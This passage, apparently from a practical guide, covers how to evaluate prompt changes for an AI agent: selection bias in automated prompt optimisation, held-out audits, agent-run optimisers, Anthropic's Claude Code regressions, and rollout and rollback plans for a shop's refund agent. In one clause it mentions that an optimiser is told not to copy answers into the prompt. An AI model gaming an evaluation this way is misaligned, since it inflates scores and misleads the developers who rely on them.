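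A rule that always picks the top-scoring prompt violates the smoothness assumption. In a simulation with nearly tied prompts, 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights. The interval also describes one finished search, so it doesn't show how good a prompt the next search would find.

A team that has already settled on a prompt can compare the old and new prompts on held-out queries, so it doesn't need this method.

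### An audit with 64 unused queries

Hu and Tang tested that simpler check. After 19 rounds of rewriting with 16 selection queries, they scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 queries not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a full search uses on its candidates. The average bias disappeared, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of a reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

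An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a single case. If the shop measures a gain of 6 points with an error of that size, the new prompt could plausibly be 12 points better or no better. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries. With noise like that in Hu and Tang's tasks, the shop would need about 230 queries to reduce the error to 3 points and about 520 to reduce it to 2.

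Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no new queries. It uses the search's records to estimate how much of each accepted gain was due to chance, and reduces the gain accordingly. Across 151 runs, this removed most of the average overstatement, but average errors for individual combinations of task and model still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The audit needs new queries but doesn't depend on a model of the noise.

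Audits are especially useful late in development, when little real improvement is left. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt on two classification tasks, again with 16 selection queries. GEPA's reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were only 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The shop shouldn't use the audit scores to choose a prompt, or the audit queries would become another selection set. After the audit, it could add those queries to the training examples and collect new audit queries from recent requests.

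### Is a selection set worth the examples it takes?

In two 2026 papers, an agent runs the whole optimisation. It has tools to test and edit prompts and read traces, and it decides what to try, when to undo a change and which prompt to submit. Both papers also challenge the usual practice of keeping the prompt that scores best on a separate selection set.

Dumitrescu and colleagues do not use a selection set. Their optimiser revises the prompt using the training examples and returns the version that scored best on those same examples. They argue that companies often have few labelled examples, so a selection set might be too small for a reliable choice and would leave fewer failures to learn from. If 10 of 40 labelled requests are set aside, for instance, each one accounts for 10 percentage points of the selection score. The optimiser's instructions discourage it from copying answers into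 the prompt. Most of its prompts scored higher than the originals on held-out tests.

Some improvements on the training examples did not carry over to the test set. For an agent that routes support requests, running on GPT-4.1 Mini, the optimiser found one prompt when given full traces and another when given only average scores. Both did better than the original prompt on the training examples, but on the test set they scored 76.3% and 72.3% respectively, below the original's 79.8%. A selection set might have led the optimiser to reject them. Dumitrescu and colleagues acknowledge that a test set reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

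In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a selection set but don't require the optimising agent to submit the prompt that scores best on it. The agent sees only the average selection score, not the individual traces. At the end it can submit any earlier prompt or write a new one based on what it has learned. On competition mathematics, it submitted a new prompt that it had never run on the selection set. That prompt scored 52.0% on the test, while the prompt with the best selection score got 49.3%.

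This evidence is weak because the test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the gap is four answers out of 150. Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran prompts five times on that competition with the same model, and their 95% intervals for individual prompts were 4 to 11 points wide.

The optimising agent had also relied on the selection set earlier in the search. After it added mathematical hints to the prompt, the training score rose from 60% to 66.7%, but the selection score was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%. The agent concluded that such hints don't generalise and began to remove them. That difference is only about two answers in 225, so the agent's conclusion may have come from noise. The case still supports using selection scores as one piece of evidence among several rather than going without them.

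Both papers' conclusions depend on a held-out test. In the support task, training scores rose even though the new prompts were worse, and the mathematics prompt had no selection score. A developer with few examples can reasonably do without a selection set, but then the held-out set is the only protection against releasing a worse prompt.

Suppose the shop had 60 labelled requests, gave 30 to the optimiser and held out the other 30. If the results varied as much as in its earlier comparison of 100 queries, the 95% interval would extend about 15 points either side of the measured gain. A test of this size could detect a disastrous prompt but could not confirm a modest improvement.

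### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

A prompt can also pass because the tests cover too little. In April 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code's prompt with a line that restricted the text between tool calls and limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added the line because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write more than its predecessor. The line had passed weeks of tests, but Anthropic withdrew it four days after its release.

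Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that had begun in early March. As part of that work, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect with a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Anthropic gives no interval for it. A team that runs many evaluations will also find some that look bad by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop.

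Another cause of the complaints was that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4. Its tests had shown slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, which seemed a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. In this case the tests had measured the drop in quality, but they couldn't show how much users would mind it.

The third fault was a bug in a change that Anthropic released on March 26. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug.

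Actual use exposed problems that the tests had missed or underrated, but identifying their causes took time. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Finding the cause of the reasoning bug took more than a week.

### Checks before and after a release

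Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and it continues to remove lines one at a time to learn what each does. For changes that might make the model less capable, it adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout. A small team can use much the same process.

If the shop added five lines to its prompt, it can run the test queries with the full prompt and then without each line in turn, for six sets of runs. This can miss problems caused by lines with overlapping effects. If two lines both tell the agent to keep replies short, removing either one may change little, even if together they stop the agent from explaining why it refused a refund. Anthropic's length limit also caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The shop should also try removing related lines together. If it tests many lines, it should use different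 queries to recheck any that seem harmful, because a few will look harmful by chance.

A prompt also needs testing on every model that will use it. Dumitrescu and colleagues compared GEPA's prompt with their own optimiser's at removing private information from requests. GEPA's prompt scored higher on GPT-4.1 Mini (93.0% to 91.4%) but lower on Qwen3.5-9B (90.5% to 95.9%). The shop should therefore repeat its tests when it changes models. If it writes a line to correct one model's behaviour, it should apply the line only to that model, as Anthropic now does.

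Changing the harness can also reverse a comparison. Dumitrescu and colleagues' prompt for insurance claims scored 80.2%, while GEPA's scored 90.3%. Their prompt often made the agent skip the submission tool. When the harness forced a final tool call, their prompt scored 94.4% and GEPA's scored 89.6%. The shop should run its final tests in the harness that customers will use. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

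In a gradual rollout, the new prompt handles a random share of real requests while the old one handles the rest. Random assignment matters because a sale or a faulty batch of kettles could also cause a difference between this week and last week. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, and the old prompt leads to a wrong payment on 2% of them and the new one on 6%. If the new prompt handles 5% of requests for a week, it will lead to about three wrong payments where the old prompt would have led to one, a difference that could easily be chance. If it handles 10% for four weeks, or 400 requests, it will lead to about 24 where the old prompt would have led to eight. The shop will notice the difference only if code or a person checks the traces of those 400 requests.

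To be able to go back to the old prompt, the shop must keep a copy of it, along with the tool descriptions, model version and harness it worked with. The shop should also decide in advance what will trigger the return. The old prompt usually leads to four wrong payments in 200 requests, so the trigger could be more than eight in the new prompt's first 200. If that happens, the shop should restore the old version before looking for the cause, since a diagnosis may take a week or more. Restoring the prompt won't recover money that the agent has already paid out, but the shop can limit the loss by capping, in the code of `issue_refund`, the total that the agent can pay under the new prompt during the rollout.
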